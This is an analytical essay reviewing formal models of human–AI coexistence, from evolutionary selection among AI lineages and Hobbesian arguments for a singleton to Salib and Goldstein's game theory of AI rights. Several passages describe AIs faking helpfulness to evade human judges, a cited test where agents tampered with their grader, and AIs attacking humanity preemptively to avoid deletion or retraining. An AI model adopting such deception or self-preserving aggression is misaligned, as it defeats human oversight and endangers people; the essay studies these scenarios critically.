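Two papers from 2026 each model humans and AIs together mathematically, and they reach different kinds of conclusion. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) treats the relationship as a mutualism, which in ecology means a relationship that benefits both species. AIs offer prediction, planning and physical help, and humans supply data, energy, maintenance and legal permission.

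The simulations track human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. An index of coexistence reaches 0.991 with moderate governance but falls to 0.320 without governance, when AIs dominate. Very heavy governance prevents domination, but the index is still only 0.352. Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 starting points, of which 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AIs, and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. Domination mostly followed when AI was already highly developed at the start.

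Several of these results follow from the assumptions alone. Chakraborty defines a society as always moving towards a higher score on a formula that rewards safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development and penalises conflict. The formula also includes a term that stops runaway growth, and it treats governance as a stabilising force. Given those definitions, the score can never fall, the society must have a resting point, and more governance must make stability easier to guarantee, so these results are not evidence that real societies behave this way. The poor result for heavy governance depends partly on the index, which counts AI development as part of successful coexistence. The 52.5% figure is a share of a grid of starting points that Chakraborty chose, so it does not measure the chance of coexistence in the real world.

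*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds competition among the AIs. Its model groups them into lineages, families that share software and infrastructure. Each AI either spends some of its resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spends everything on making more copies. Occasionally a fault hits a whole lineage at once. Humans then repair some of its members and try to favour those that helped.

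Helping humans therefore works like insurance. A lineage that never helps grows faster in normal times but may lose almost everything in a crash. Because growth compounds, a lineage in which some members help and others don't can outgrow a lineage that commits wholly to either. If repairs are all that humans offer, selection favours this share of aligned behaviour, with negative results counting as zero and results above 1 counting as 1:

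*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a crash in each AI generation, *c* is the fraction of its resources an AI gives up by helping, *s* is how accurately humans direct their repairs, and *h* is the lineage's ability to repair itself divided by the humans' ability to repair it.

Suppose crashes have a 2% chance and helping carries a 10% penalty. If humans judge perfectly and the lineage cannot repair itself, selection favours a lineage that helps 20% of the time. If humans are 90% accurate, the share drops to about 8%, and below about 86% accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect judgement, the share is zero once the lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

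These conditions may not last. A growing AI population can spread human repair work too thinly to matter, and lineages may need fewer resources to develop self-repair than to rely on humans. The humans who check AI behaviour do the work while everyone shares the benefit, so the checking may die out too.

Humans may die out even if some AI behaviour helps them. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds up human population growth, that other AI activity slows it, and that both effects increase as AIs come to outnumber humans. If the harm and the benefit are equally strong and have no upper limit, at least half of AI behaviour has to be aligned for humans to survive, far more than the 20% in the example.

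They also ran 1,000 simulations in which AIs could repair themselves and 32% of their behaviour had to be aligned. The runs differed only in the timing of crashes, and humans came out ahead in 52% of them. In one run, five crashes in the first human generation held the AIs back long enough for humans to multiply. In another, there was only one early crash, and humans headed for extinction. If AIs could not repair themselves at all, humans never died out, because fewer humans meant fewer repairs and so fewer AIs.

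The prediction of extinction comes largely from the assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume the harm to humans rather than deriving it from a market for jobs or land, and they put no limit on how far the AI population can grow. This is why growth rates are decisive here, although they do not affect who survives in the Lotka–Volterra example. Lo and Zhao also assume that AIs adopt the favoured mix of behaviour at once, although the delay was between 12 and 45 human generations in three cases where they calculated it. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

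A more robust result is that mutual dependence alone does not favour helpful AIs. If help from one lineage makes humans richer and humans then build more AIs of every kind, the selfish lineages gain just as much without using any resources to help. Helpful lineages need some reward that the others don't get. It follows from competition among AIs and doesn't depend on the assumptions about harm to humans. Chakraborty's model contains no rival lineages, so the problem cannot arise in it.

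### Who does the selecting

So far, people decide which AIs to train, sell and keep running, so AIs are more like crops than weeds. This is a good reason to doubt that selection will soon work against humans. But each buyer chooses what suits itself, and a company may prefer an agent that makes it money by harming someone else.

Rules can change which agents do best. Suppose breaking a law earns an agent's owner 10, the authorities catch one breach in five, and the fine is 60. The average breach then loses 2, and law-abiding agents outperform the rest. But if some agents learn to hide so well that the authorities catch only one of their breaches in ten, their average breach gains 4, and the same fine favours agents that are good at hiding.

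Lo and Zhao find a similar limit when humans penalize AIs they judge to be unhelpful by restricting their copying. In their example, the judges are wrong 10% of the time, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, and faking help reduces it by 15%. Genuine helpers grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an AI's growth. With a smaller penalty, AIs that ignore humans grow faster. With a larger one, AIs that fake help do, because the judges sometimes penalize genuine helpers by mistake but never penalize successful fakers.

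Agents can already attempt this kind of evasion. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Good rules also have to last. In Lo and Zhao's model, if restrictions end, humans stop favouring helpful AIs and helping puts an AI at a 5% disadvantage, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs falls by more than 90% within a single human generation. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection. But selfish agents could still multiply in a country that refused to join.

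### Whether good values can compete

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is confident that human labour will not compete with advanced AI in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. A security guard does the work of protecting a family, but the parents direct that work out of love for their children. Similarly, AIs could do all the world's work for human purposes.

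Carlsmith thinks that part of the problem would remain even if engineers could make AIs pursue any values they liked. Some competition leaves everyone worse off, as an arms race does, so the competitors have a reason to agree to stop. He is fairly optimistic about such cases, but he worries more that some values are better at winning than others.

An AI's values can affect how well it competes. They would make little difference if an AI that wants to help people could copy every move of a rival that wants to make paperclips, up to the point where each uses the resources it has gathered. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after an essay by Paul Christiano. It fails for what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which consist of wanting to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust-like AI might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which neither the helper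 nor the paperclip maker would want to do. They also couldn't bargain with it to stop the waste, because the waste is what it wants. Other values bring more familiar handicaps. An agent that refuses to lie has fewer options, and one that protects frail human bodies has something to defend that its rivals don't.

Carlsmith leaves open whether good values would lose. Wasting resources may give little advantage in space, and there may be no single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Even a world of locust-like minds might contain consciousness and variety. Still, he concludes that the best futures would probably require firm limits on competition, such as a ban on creating minds of this kind. This also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to enforce the ban could become a tyranny or stop all further growth and learning. He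 compares such an authority to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

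## The view that diverging kinds need a common ruler

Carlsmith worries about an authority strong enough to ban dangerous kinds of mind. On another view, kinds that keep diverging can live in peace only under such an authority, so they must accept its dangers. Hobbes made the classic argument for this view in *Leviathan*, which he published in 1651 as the English civil wars were ending.

### Why peaceful parties might strike first

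Hobbes thought that people without a ruler fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. Fear can lead them to attack neighbours from whom they want nothing. Suppose most kinds of mind would gladly stay within "modest bounds", as Hobbes put it, but a few enjoy conquest. Each victory makes the conquerors stronger, so kinds that only defend themselves will eventually lose. A peaceful kind that foresees this has a reason to subdue its neighbours while it can, and they have the same reason to subdue it. Hobbes thought the only way out was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe.

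Hobbes allowed an exception for kings, who have no ruler above them and face each other like gladiators with weapons drawn, yet whose subjects can still work and trade. Large groups may therefore manage without a common ruler even if individuals cannot. How well they manage depends largely on how much one of them could gain by attacking first.

The offence-defence balance matters here. Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, describes it as the idea that some conditions favour attackers and others defenders. For example, mountains favour defenders, while open ground favours attackers. Technology can also change the balance, as machine guns arguably did in the trenches of the First World War.

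Suppose A and B are equally strong and dispute a pot worth 100, and war would cost each 10. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, attacking is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to either side. Each will therefore demand at least 60 to stay peaceful, and no split of 100 gives both that much. If attacking first raises the chance of winning only to 0.55, attacking is worth 45, and an even split keeps the peace. A peaceful split is possible only if the first attacker's chance of winning is at most 0.6.

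Neither side in this example has misjudged the odds or is in decline, so war can occur without mutual optimism or a power shift. A ruler could help by reliably imposing a penalty of 15 on whoever attacked first. The value of attacking would then fall from 60 to 45, and both sides could accept an even split.

### Descendants who spread through space

The purest modern version of Hobbes's argument concerns the distant descendants of humans. Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, summarised it in a 2018 essay for Nautilus. Torres assumes there are no advanced aliens, so every party to the conflict has human ancestors.

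The argument starts from the claim that settlers on each planet would evolve to suit it, as animals do on separate islands, and that technology would change them much faster. Their descendants might think and feel differently and have different lifespans, and each group would develop its own religions and governments. The groups would then struggle to read each other's intentions. Some might doubt that the others were conscious, and so see nothing wrong in harming them.

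Without trust, they would face a security dilemma, in which each side's preparations to defend itself look to the other like preparations to attack. Both sides arm in response, and the risk of war rises even if both want peace.

On Earth, a government can break this spiral by policing both sides. Torres thinks no government could do so between the stars because it would respond too slowly, like police who turn up three weeks after a robbery. A signal sent to the planet Gliese 581 d in 2018 would arrive in 2038. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back.

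Threats of retaliation might not work either, because among billions of species the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Defences have also often lagged behind new weapons, and even a short lag could be fatal if a weapon can destroy a whole civilisation.

Torres concludes that humanity should put off colonising space for as long as possible. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a commentary on the academic paper behind the essay, points out that even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

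The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a similar case about our own solar system in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). While writing the book, he explained in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016) that settlers would probably become several intelligent species, and that the civilian technology they needed would have far more destructive potential than nuclear weapons. For example, equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also aim one at it.

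### Whether distance causes war or prevents it

The same distances that stop a government from policing the stars also make it harder to attack anyone there. The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković makes this point in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), a reply to Torres. Defenders would have their supplies and sensors close by, while an attacker would have to bring everything across light-years of space. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the attacker had come for. An attacker who wanted raw materials could take them from one of billions of undefended stars instead.

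In the bargaining model, distance raises the cost of war and shrinks the prize. A prize worth 20 is not worth a war that costs 25, even if victory is certain. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* adds that colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate would have little to fight about.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge examined the offence-defence balance in an imagined war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart, each home to a civilisation that can use the energy of all its stars. He concluded that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a prepared defender, and probably more than it could gain by winning.

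In a talk based on the essay, Wiblin goes through the possible weapons. A laser powered by a whole galaxy could deliver about 10<sup>35</sup> watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a planet on a predictable orbit, but a habitat that kept changing course could be almost anywhere by then. A missile could steer towards such a habitat, but at 90% of the speed of light it would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender would only need to nudge it off course, which takes much less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would have to slow down at its destination, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

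This is speculative, as Millidge admits, but it suggests that defence gets easier with distance. It also means that one of Torres's premises weakens another, because where distances are too great for a government to keep order, war usually takes too many resources to be worthwhile, so there is less need for a government.

There are exceptions. An attacker that hated the other side's way of life might accept enormous losses to destroy it. Millidge also thinks that a young civilisation without prepared defences would be easy to destroy. An established civilisation that feared a future rival might therefore attack while the rival was still weak. Goldstein worries about the same problem of shifting power. Wiblin notes that humans are the most vulnerable, because we live on one planet whose orbit anyone could predict far into the future.

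Nearer Earth, it is less clear whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that recent advances favour attackers, while the article in Inkstick argues that networks of thousands of satellites favour defenders. Deudney's fears about our solar system are therefore harder to dismiss than Torres's fears about distant stars.

### Whether different minds will be hostile

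Ćirković also doubts that different kinds of mind would be hostile to each other. He thinks natural selection produced aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin, and expects minds that no longer evolve biologically to lose these traits. He grants that clashing goals could still cause conflict, but thinks anyone who expects this to lead to war has to show why.

This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that future minds will inherit human tempers, but a weaker one to Hobbes, because fear of a first strike requires no aggressive instinct. In the example of A and B, each side only has to prefer 60 to 50. Hendrycks's argument about selection among AIs is also a reason to doubt that minds without biology would escape selection.

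Ćirković's best objection is that Torres's reasoning also applies to Earth. New technology will probably diversify minds here too, and enemies on one planet can reach each other much more easily than enemies light-years apart. If diversity leads to war, we should be even more eager to suppress it on Earth, a conclusion Ćirković finds repugnant. He adds that the worst atrocities in history, including the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. Such attempts happen only where there is diversity to suppress, so they don't prove that diversity is safe, but they do show how dangerous a powerful ruler can be.

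### The case for a singleton, and its price

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a singleton. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent colonies were within reach.

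Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that powers acting separately cannot. It could stop arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war, and prevent a race to use up the resources of space. It could also change which traits help a mind to multiply, so that competition no longer favoured harmful ones. That would address much of the worry about displacement, because no kind could gain by growing beyond what the rules allow.

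A singleton could be a democratic world republic rather than a dictator. It could also be a machine that people hardly notice, which only guarantees security and leaves everyone to live as they like, or even a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces. Many kinds of mind could exist under any of these.

A bad singleton, however, would have no rivals to limit the damage. When a single country fails, its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and its reformers can copy what works elsewhere. Nobody could do these things under a bad singleton, and Bostrom thinks that better surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. A good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving different societies within it.

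A singleton that serves one kind ends plurality immediately, and one that begins as a neutral referee might end it too. A superintelligent machine acting as referee would be a kind of mind in control of all the others. If the referee is an elected government, the kind that copies itself fastest may eventually win every election. If officials run it, each kind has a reason to get its own members into those posts before the others do. The kinds would then compete for control of the government, recreating the conflict Hobbes thought a common ruler would prevent.

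Setting up a referee is also dangerous. The referee has to become stronger than every kind it polices, and the kinds have to give up their arms without knowing how it will use its strength later. This is another commitment problem, because the kinds would have to trust the referee.

Bostrom nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One route would be a breakthrough in AI that gave its owner a decisive lead. Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have closed off conquest, the usual route to a world state, because countries can now destroy each other much more easily than they can conquer each other. An AI breakthrough might make conquest feasible again.

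### Deudney's alternative and Crawford's federation

Deudney fears a world hierarchy as well as war, and he thinks expansion into space would make such a hierarchy more likely. Whoever placed enough weapons in orbit could dominate everyone on Earth. Large energy or engineering projects in space would have military uses whatever their builders intended. And if other worlds became a threat, Earth would have to unite and arm itself, which could turn even a free world government into a tyranny.

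He prefers "mutual restraints", binding limits that the parties place on each other while they reduce their weapons and make them slower to use. For example, he has suggested giving a global agency control of part of the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons, so that no country could launch alone. He regards this as a form of world government, but not a world state, because no single centre would hold all the force. In the example of A and B, if slower weapons reduced the first attacker's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.55, the two sides could keep the peace without a ruler, though they would still need a way to detect cheating.

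In a 2022 review of *Dark Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford writes that Deudney would also have humanity wait at least several centuries before settling space. Crawford thinks the wait would be unnecessary under a federation, in which a central government handles only what its members cannot handle alone. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), he proposes that new colonies join one as soon as they are founded, so that they never become independent rivals. His model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 and has had only one war between its members.

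Crawford answers the worry about size with an idea from Deudney's own book. Effective distance is the time a message takes to travel between two places. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. In 1787, when delegates drafted the US constitution, a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. By this measure, the solar system is smaller than the original United States was. The argument doesn't extend to the stars, where a message can take decades. However, Ćirković compares such delays to those of ancient empires and notes that longer lives would make them easier to bear.

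The American example is less helpful on differences between members. Crawford acknowledges the political theorist Hans Morgenthau's objection that Americans felt they were one people before they formed a state. Crawford hopes that seeing the Earth from space will give humans a similar sense of unity, but this would do little to unite them with minds of another kind. The constitution kept the peace among the states for more than seventy years while millions of people inside them had no rights, and the one war between the states was over slavery. A federation of different kinds of mind could fail in the same way if it protected its members but left some kinds out.

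### Minds that share one planet

Some premises of the argument are stronger when the different minds live together on Earth. Companies can release a new kind of AI within months, so minds can diverge much faster than they would through evolution. People already disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious. An attack may also be hard to trace, since many copies of one model can act at once. And minds on one planet share its land, energy and networks, so they have more to fight over than isolated colonies would.

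Mutual incomprehension is less certain, at least for AIs that learned from human writing and that humans can still inspect.

Distance is no longer an obstacle to government, but differences in speed could become one. If some AIs thought a thousand times faster than people, a week-long decision by a human court would seem to them to take 19 years, nearly as long as a signal takes to reach Gliese 581 d. A ruler would probably need fast AIs of its own to police them, which makes a neutral human referee harder to imagine.

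Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no single answer even to the narrower question of whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace. The balance may also differ for each side, because software can keep copies of itself in many places, as Millidge's scattered habitats do, and humans can't.

Hobbes's argument also assumes that people are roughly equal in power. He thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others, so everyone had something to gain from a common ruler. Humans and AIs may be close enough in power for this to hold for a while. But if one kind became strong enough to defeat all the others together, it would have no reason to submit to a common ruler and could make itself the ruler.

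## The view that trade and private law keep the peace

If a common ruler is unavailable or too dangerous, ordinary courts might help keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein is the same writer who fears that bargaining between humans and AIs will break down. The proposed rights are meant to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or can suffer. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies, which are not human and pursue their own goals, already have these rights almost everywhere.

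The proposal applies to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would face a real risk in a war. It also assumes that their goals differ at least partly from their owners' goals.

### The game under present law

Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it, which may alter or delete it at will with the backing of courts and police. Salib and Goldstein argue that the company will usually want to do so, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An employee with unusual goals can use their weekends and salary to pursue them, but an AI can't, because the company owns all its time and everything it earns.

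An AI that foresees its deletion has a reason to act first. Killing or tricking one chief executive would not protect the AI, because governments would probably side with the company. Its best attack is therefore one that permanently disables humanity. The company gets the whole benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back.

In the model, each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

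| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Humans face the same choice, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma with much higher stakes than the one about arming.

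The dilemma exists only because a lone attacker gets more than the 3,000 it would get by leaving a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce other games, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. If a lone attacker got only 2,500, because it would lose services that only the other side provides, attacking a peaceful opponent would pay less than ignoring it, and peace could last without any new rights. But each side would have to depend on the other. If attacking a peaceful opponent were still worth 4,000 to AIs and only 2,500 to humans, AIs would attack whatever humans did, and humans who foresaw this would attack too. Relying on AIs for electricity and supplies therefore makes humans no safer unless the AIs also rely on humans.

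### Why penalties and a right not to be shut down fall short

Humans normally deter violence by punishing it. Salib and Goldstein think punishment would add little here, because an AI in this game already expects humans to delete it or rewrite its goals if they can. A further threat can't make its prospects much worse. In the same way, a robber who already faces the death penalty for robbery has no legal reason to spare the witnesses.

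A right not to be shut down seems to address the cause more directly. To test it, Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans may no longer destroy AIs but may still exploit them, by making them work almost entirely for human purposes. AIs can attack or obey:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

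AIs now prefer obeying to fighting back, since they get 1,500 instead of 1,000. Humans prefer exploiting obedient AIs to leaving them alone, since they get 3,500 instead of 3,000. The result is peace, but if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would do better to attack.

This peace is also fragile. The right works by moving 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 to the AIs. AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. Oddly, this means the right can fail when the payoff for aggression is smaller. Salib and Goldstein show that if the payoff for a lone attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right can satisfy both sides.

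Their other objection is that AIs would have no reason to believe humans would honor the right. It takes from humans whatever it gives to AIs, so humans will always be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expect AIs to become stronger. If AIs expect humans to withdraw it, they are back in the first game.

Such a right would be enough for the AI in Saklakov's model, if the AI believed in it, because that AI wants only to keep running. The AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model also want resources for their own projects, which survival alone doesn't provide.

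### How contracts change the payoffs

A sale without a court has the same structure as the first game, with smaller numbers. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the goods are worth only 1 to the seller but 6 to the buyer, who could pay 3 for them. Both would then end up with 3. But a buyer who receives the goods first does better by not paying, and a seller who receives the money first does better by not delivering. A court changes this by making whoever breaks the deal pay damages and legal costs. The buyer's payoff comes first:

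| | No court | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the deal** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Only the seller keeps it** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Only the buyer keeps it** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Neither keeps it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With a court, keeping the deal pays better whatever the other side does, 3 instead of 2 or 2 instead of 1.

Salib and Goldstein explain why such a contract can't be used to outlaw war. If AIs broke a peace treaty and won, no human court would be left to hear the case, and perhaps no humans to bring it. The AIs that could have sued would likewise be gone if humans broke the treaty and won.

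Courts can, however, enforce small deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. If the buyer didn't provide the computing time, the AI could sue. A conflict over all the world's resources would become a long series of trades, each small enough for a court to handle and each leaving both parties better off. That mutual gain is the main difference between these deals and a right not to be shut down, which only moves value from one side to the other. Present law makes such deals nearly impossible, because an AI cannot enforce a contract and its owner may take whatever it earns.

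For contract rights to work, an AI also needs property rights and the right to sue for harm. Without property, it would have no reason to work for payment, and if it could not sue, anyone could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted worse terms. The Portuguese Inquisition shows how insecure property harms trade. It seized all the assets of the merchants it convicted, often from rich families of Jewish descent, so their creditors could not recover their loans. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones.

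Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights. A right to self-improvement could shift power quickly. A right to privacy would let AIs hide their abilities, so the two sides would be more likely to misjudge who would win a war. A right to reproduce could let AIs outnumber humans many times over. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights.

It may be hard to grant AIs some of these rights without granting more. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, notes that the American tradition reserved rights such as free speech for human beings. But law develops by analogy, and the rights companies already have could support an argument for AI personhood. The corporate precedent that makes contract rights for AIs look ordinary may therefore also help an AI's lawyers argue for more.

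### How much the future has to matter

Even with good courts, either side could abandon trade and attack. Trade has to be valuable enough to prevent this, and most of its value lies in the future.

In the simplest case, a buyer and seller trade repeatedly without a court, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first column of the table. Each deals honestly until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. Let *w* be the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower if a trader is impatient or if the relationship may end.

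- Honest trade is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ... = 3/(1 − *w*).
- Cheating is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when *w* is 0.5 or more. At 0.5, both are worth 6. At 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so trade collapses.

Repeated dealing can thus keep traders honest without any law, which raises the question of what courts add. In *Order Without Law*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that close-knit neighbours settle most disputes through custom and reputation. Salib and Goldstein reply that such customs work when the same few people keep dealing with each other, but that an economy with AIs would involve vast numbers of strangers.

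War differs from cheating because the victim may not survive to retaliate. An attacker gives up all future trade but takes whatever is left after the war. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, trade worth 3 a round is worth at most 30 in total, however many rounds there are, so it deters only an attacker who expects net spoils below 30.

The best-known number in Salib and Goldstein's model depends on giving distant trades the same weight as present ones. They set the gain from a successful attack at 5,000 and the gain from each trade at 3, and calculate that trade is worth more after 1,667 rounds. They add in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only if each round counts for more than 0.9994 times as much as the one before. At 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000.

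A weight of 0.9994 is less demanding than it looks if rounds are short. With one trade a day, it amounts to about 0.80 a year, so an AI that cared four-fifths as much about next year as about this one would almost have enough reason to keep the peace. With one trade a year, the AI would have to care nearly as much about next year as about this one. Peace depends on how much trade yields per year compared with the spoils of war. At a yearly weight of 0.9, yearly gains from trade have to exceed a tenth of the spoils.

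Even a patient AI may put a low weight on the future if it doesn't expect to last. If a company replaces its models every few months, each model has little future to protect, unless it cares what its successors receive. This supports giving AIs some security along with the right to trade, even though security alone fails in Salib and Goldstein's model.

The model may also understate the incentive to attack, because it gives an attacker the same total payoff no matter when it attacks. The appendix to Salib and Goldstein's article gives an example with three rounds. Each round of cooperation is worth 4 to each side, a lone attacker gets 10, and each side gets 2 if both attack. Three rounds of trade yield 12, which is more than the 10 from attacking. But an attacker in the last round has already earned 8 from trade, and the model still gives it only 10 in total, as if the attack had erased its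 earlier gains.

If it kept the 8, it would finish with 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, which would leave them less reason to wait in the second, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round, but their short example works only because of how it counts the spoils.

### The danger of expecting an attack

If trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, peace becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, because each side does best by matching what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

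The more trade is worth, the less confident each side needs to be that the other won't attack. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the other side's chance of attacking is below one half. If it is worth 5,100, that chance has to be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein are optimistic because they expect the gains from trade to be huge. They also mention a test called risk dominance, which picks the choice that does better when the other side is equally likely to do either. Trade passes this test only when it is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 trades instead of 1,667.

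This gives law a role even if it cannot force anyone to keep the peace. Critics who think that only power matters in world politics might say that AIs will get rights if and when it suits the strong. Salib and Goldstein answer that companies, judges and police mostly follow existing law, and that changing it takes time. A statute granting AIs rights would also show publicly that humans intend to trade, and could be what Schelling called a focal point.

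### Whether trade has kept the peace among humans

There is some evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist Saumitra Jha, who found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. They also cite an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, who gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks. Those given the chance were more likely to vote for peace.

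The evidence cited for relations between states is work by John Oneal and Bruce Russett covering 1885 to 1992, and a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider. About twice as many studies in the review linked trade with peace as with conflict, but a count of studies can't show how much trade reduces the risk of war.

A link between trade and peace also doesn't show which causes the other. Merchants avoid places where they expect fighting, so peace may produce trade, or an alliance or undisputed border may produce both. The Indian comparison has a similar weakness, since merchants may have settled in cities that were already tolerant. The Israeli experiment randomly assigned who could trade, so it gives much better evidence of cause. But it measured votes, not violence, and it is a guide only to the human side of a conflict with AIs.

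Salib and Goldstein have become more cautious. In the 2024 draft of their article, they wrote that the gains from trade are why countries that depend on each other fight less. In the 2026 version, they wrote only that these gains "may be" the reason.

The usual counterexample is 1914, when Germany and Russia went to war even though Germany was Russia's largest trading partner. A defender of trade can answer that the crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had fought a bitter tariff war a few years earlier. But the case is still awkward for Salib and Goldstein, because they name the First World War as one that a power shift arguably caused. They expect rights based on trade to avoid this danger because both sides gain from them. If Germany did fight to stop Russia's rise, extensive trade between the two countries did not prevent such a war.

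Trade doesn't remove the commitment problem that a power shift creates, unless something also limits the shift. Suppose trade is worth 3 a round to humans, and they value each round at 0.9 times the one before. Trade that continues indefinitely is then worth 30 to them, but it is worth only 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13 if they expect AIs to be strong enough to seize everything after three rounds. In that case, an attack today that would yield 10 is the better choice, although it would be a mistake if the balance of power were stable.

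### Whether rights would make AIs too strong

Private-law rights could themselves shift power, because an AI with money could buy computing time, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer this objection by dividing AIs according to their power.

They argue that rights would make little difference to weak AIs, which humans could still control, or to AIs that could defeat humanity without losing anything, which nothing would hold back anyway. That leaves AIs of moderate power. In the model, conflict with them is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. The danger is that an AI uses the delay to grow until it neither fears a war with humans nor gains from trade with them. Humans would then have no chance in a war they might have won earlier.

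This answer relies heavily on the claim that conflict is otherwise certain. Suppose instead that the chance of conflict without rights is 10% and that humans would lose half the time, so their risk of defeat is 5%. If rights cut the chance of conflict to 6% but AIs were by then sure to win, the risk of defeat would rise to 6% even though war had become less likely. People who doubt that present law leads to war therefore have more reason to worry about the proposal than people who accept the model.

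To slow the growth of AI power, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would have to report how they used their computing power and share copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much closer it brought the AI to being ungovernable, even if the AI had not yet harmed anyone. These duties could have some effect once AIs have the rights, because an AI that owns property and can make contracts has something to lose.

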